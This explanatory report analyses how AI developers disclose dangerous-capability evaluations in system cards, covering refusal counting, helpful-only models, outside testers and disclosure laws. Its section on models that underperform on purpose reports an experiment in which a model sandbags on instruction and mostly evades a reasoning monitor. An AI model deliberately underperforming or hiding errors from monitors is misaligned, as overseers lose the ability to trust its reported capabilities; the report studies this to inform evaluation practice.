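OpenAI's method is cautious because it assumes that the model could correctly answer every question it refuses. Training a model to refuse more often therefore raises its adjusted ability score even if its abilities have not improved. OpenAI noticed this in its own results and attributes most of the large jumps in the adjusted scores to refusal training.

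A helpful-only version would remove most of this uncertainty. OpenAI used a helpful-only version in three of its four current tests for the next level, Critical, at which a model could help an expert create a new kind of threat. It scored about the same as the version with refusals. The version with refusals scored 0.42 at predicting how well coronaviruses enter cells and the helpful-only version scored 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. The scores for predicting how mutations change a protein were 0.40 with refusals and 0.35 for the helpful-only version, against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI reported the higher protein score in its summary table, which is a sensible precaution because the training that removes refusals may also have damaged the model's skills.

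Results for the mitigated model vary just as much with the method. In OpenAI's test, Astra without its filters scored 0.998 out of 1 for responding safely to the most severe biological requests. SecureBio tested a version with mitigations, which refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 66.2% of them, and Astra was a clear improvement by either measure. The two organisations used different requests and graders, and some of the answers that SecureBio counted against the model may have been harmless.

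Readers can't subtract either of these figures from the ability scores, because the ability tests used different questions. The card supports the conclusions that Astra knows a great deal about laboratory work and usually declines to share the most dangerous parts. It doesn't show what share of Astra's dangerous knowledge an ordinary user could still obtain. To find out, OpenAI would have to ask the helpful-only version and the finished service the same dangerous questions.

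### Models that underperform on purpose

Helpful-only versions avoid open refusals, but a model might also give wrong answers deliberately. To test whether it would notice this, OpenAI gave Astra 400 questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the benchmark family that Bowen and colleagues had used for chemistry, and told the model to do badly. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then used a monitor to check the model's written reasoning for signs that the errors were deliberate.

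When Astra was also instructed to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret. Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result doesn't suggest that its published scores are false, but it does mean that the monitor is a weaker check against false scores in future.

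Anthropic has looked for the same problem in its real test results. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The transcripts came from two partly trained versions, the final version, and a helpful-only version.

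This check is useful, and any developer could run it. Its value depends on whether the grader can recognise a deliberate error, which OpenAI's experiment suggests is getting harder. Readers would also want separate results for each version, because refusals are expected in the final model but mean that the ability score is too low in the helpful-only version.

### Comparisons with reporting standards

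The review by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, which applied the STREAM standard, remains the most detailed attempt to score company reports. The biology chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card is strong on several points that such a review would check. OpenAI gives the number of questions, explains who wrote them, compares the model with human experts and states how it counted refusals. Its general description of elicitation is much less detailed. OpenAI writes that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", where scaffolding means software that helps a model work through a task. A reader can't tell from this how hard the testers tried.

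Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the long system cards for more than 20 models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, into trading cards for non-specialists. Readers can compare the safety evidence for each model and look for gaps. A gap in a system card may mean either that the company didn't run a test or that it chose not to publish the result.

The FAR.AI survey and the STREAM review each measured companies against a standard that the researchers had proposed or helped to write, not against the law. Both were published before SB 53 took effect. A company could do poorly on STREAM and still comply with SB 53, which requires only summaries.

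### Whether the laws changed what companies publish

System cards published before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 already contain much of what later cards do. OpenAI reported results for o1 with and without mitigations in 2024. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covered expert red-teaming, trials of whether the model helped people acquire biological weapons, and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. In July 2025, OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent reported on refusals of prohibited requests. Counting refusals as correct answers also predates the law, since OpenAI describes the practice as consistent with its earlier cards.

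Outside testers' access has changed more. The 2025 survey found that independent testers had mostly worked with mitigated models. In 2026, SecureBio examined a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without biological mitigations (described in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*) and received similar versions of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

SB 53 is an unlikely cause because it doesn't require companies to give outsiders access. The EU's Code, which OpenAI has signed, is a more likely cause because it generally does require this.

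OpenAI also had a practical reason to give SecureBio access. It got an important flaw fixed before launch, which a company might reasonably want with or without a law. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and reported the weakness behind its filters four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November and released the model on 17 November. SecureBio's own account did not become public until 2 December.

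Another newer feature is a chapter on how OpenAI uses its models internally. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI attributes its internal controls to its Preparedness Framework and the Hugging Face break-in, and doesn't credit SB 53. The law could still have had an indirect effect, because breaking a promise about internal controls in a published framework has more serious consequences than it did in 2025.

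Bowen and colleagues presented Anthropic's statements about crossed thresholds as the minimum that every company should publish, but they might not welcome how its reporting has changed since. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its safety policy that puts less weight on such yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall judgment of risk, according to hugobowne's *Section 2*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic now also publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models together.

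An overall judgment can include evidence that a threshold leaves out, such as how well the mitigations work, but it is harder for outsiders to check because the company doesn't commit in advance to what would count as a bad result. SB 53 allows either approach, as long as the framework describes how the company sets and assesses its thresholds.

Comparing dates can't separate the effect of SB 53 from the effects of other changes at about the same time. The EU's rules began to apply in August 2025. Models became much more capable, and OpenAI's framework requires stronger protections for a model at the Critical level, which gives the company more to describe. The break-ins of summer 2026 put both companies under pressure to explain their testing. Every large developer also came under SB 53 on the same day, so there is no similar group of companies outside the law to compare them with.

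OpenAI and Anthropic are also poor cases for judging the effect of a disclosure law, because they published more than most of their competitors before any law required it. The effect should be easiest to see at the companies that published almost nothing in early 2025. If Meta had gone from one sentence to a full set of scores in its first card of 2026, for example, the law would be a plausible explanation.

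Readers also can't learn from public cards about tests that a company ran but left out. The EU's AI Office is better placed to find these tests, because signatories must send it all the results relevant to a model's systemic risks. It could compare those results with the cards for the same models to see what companies choose not to publish.
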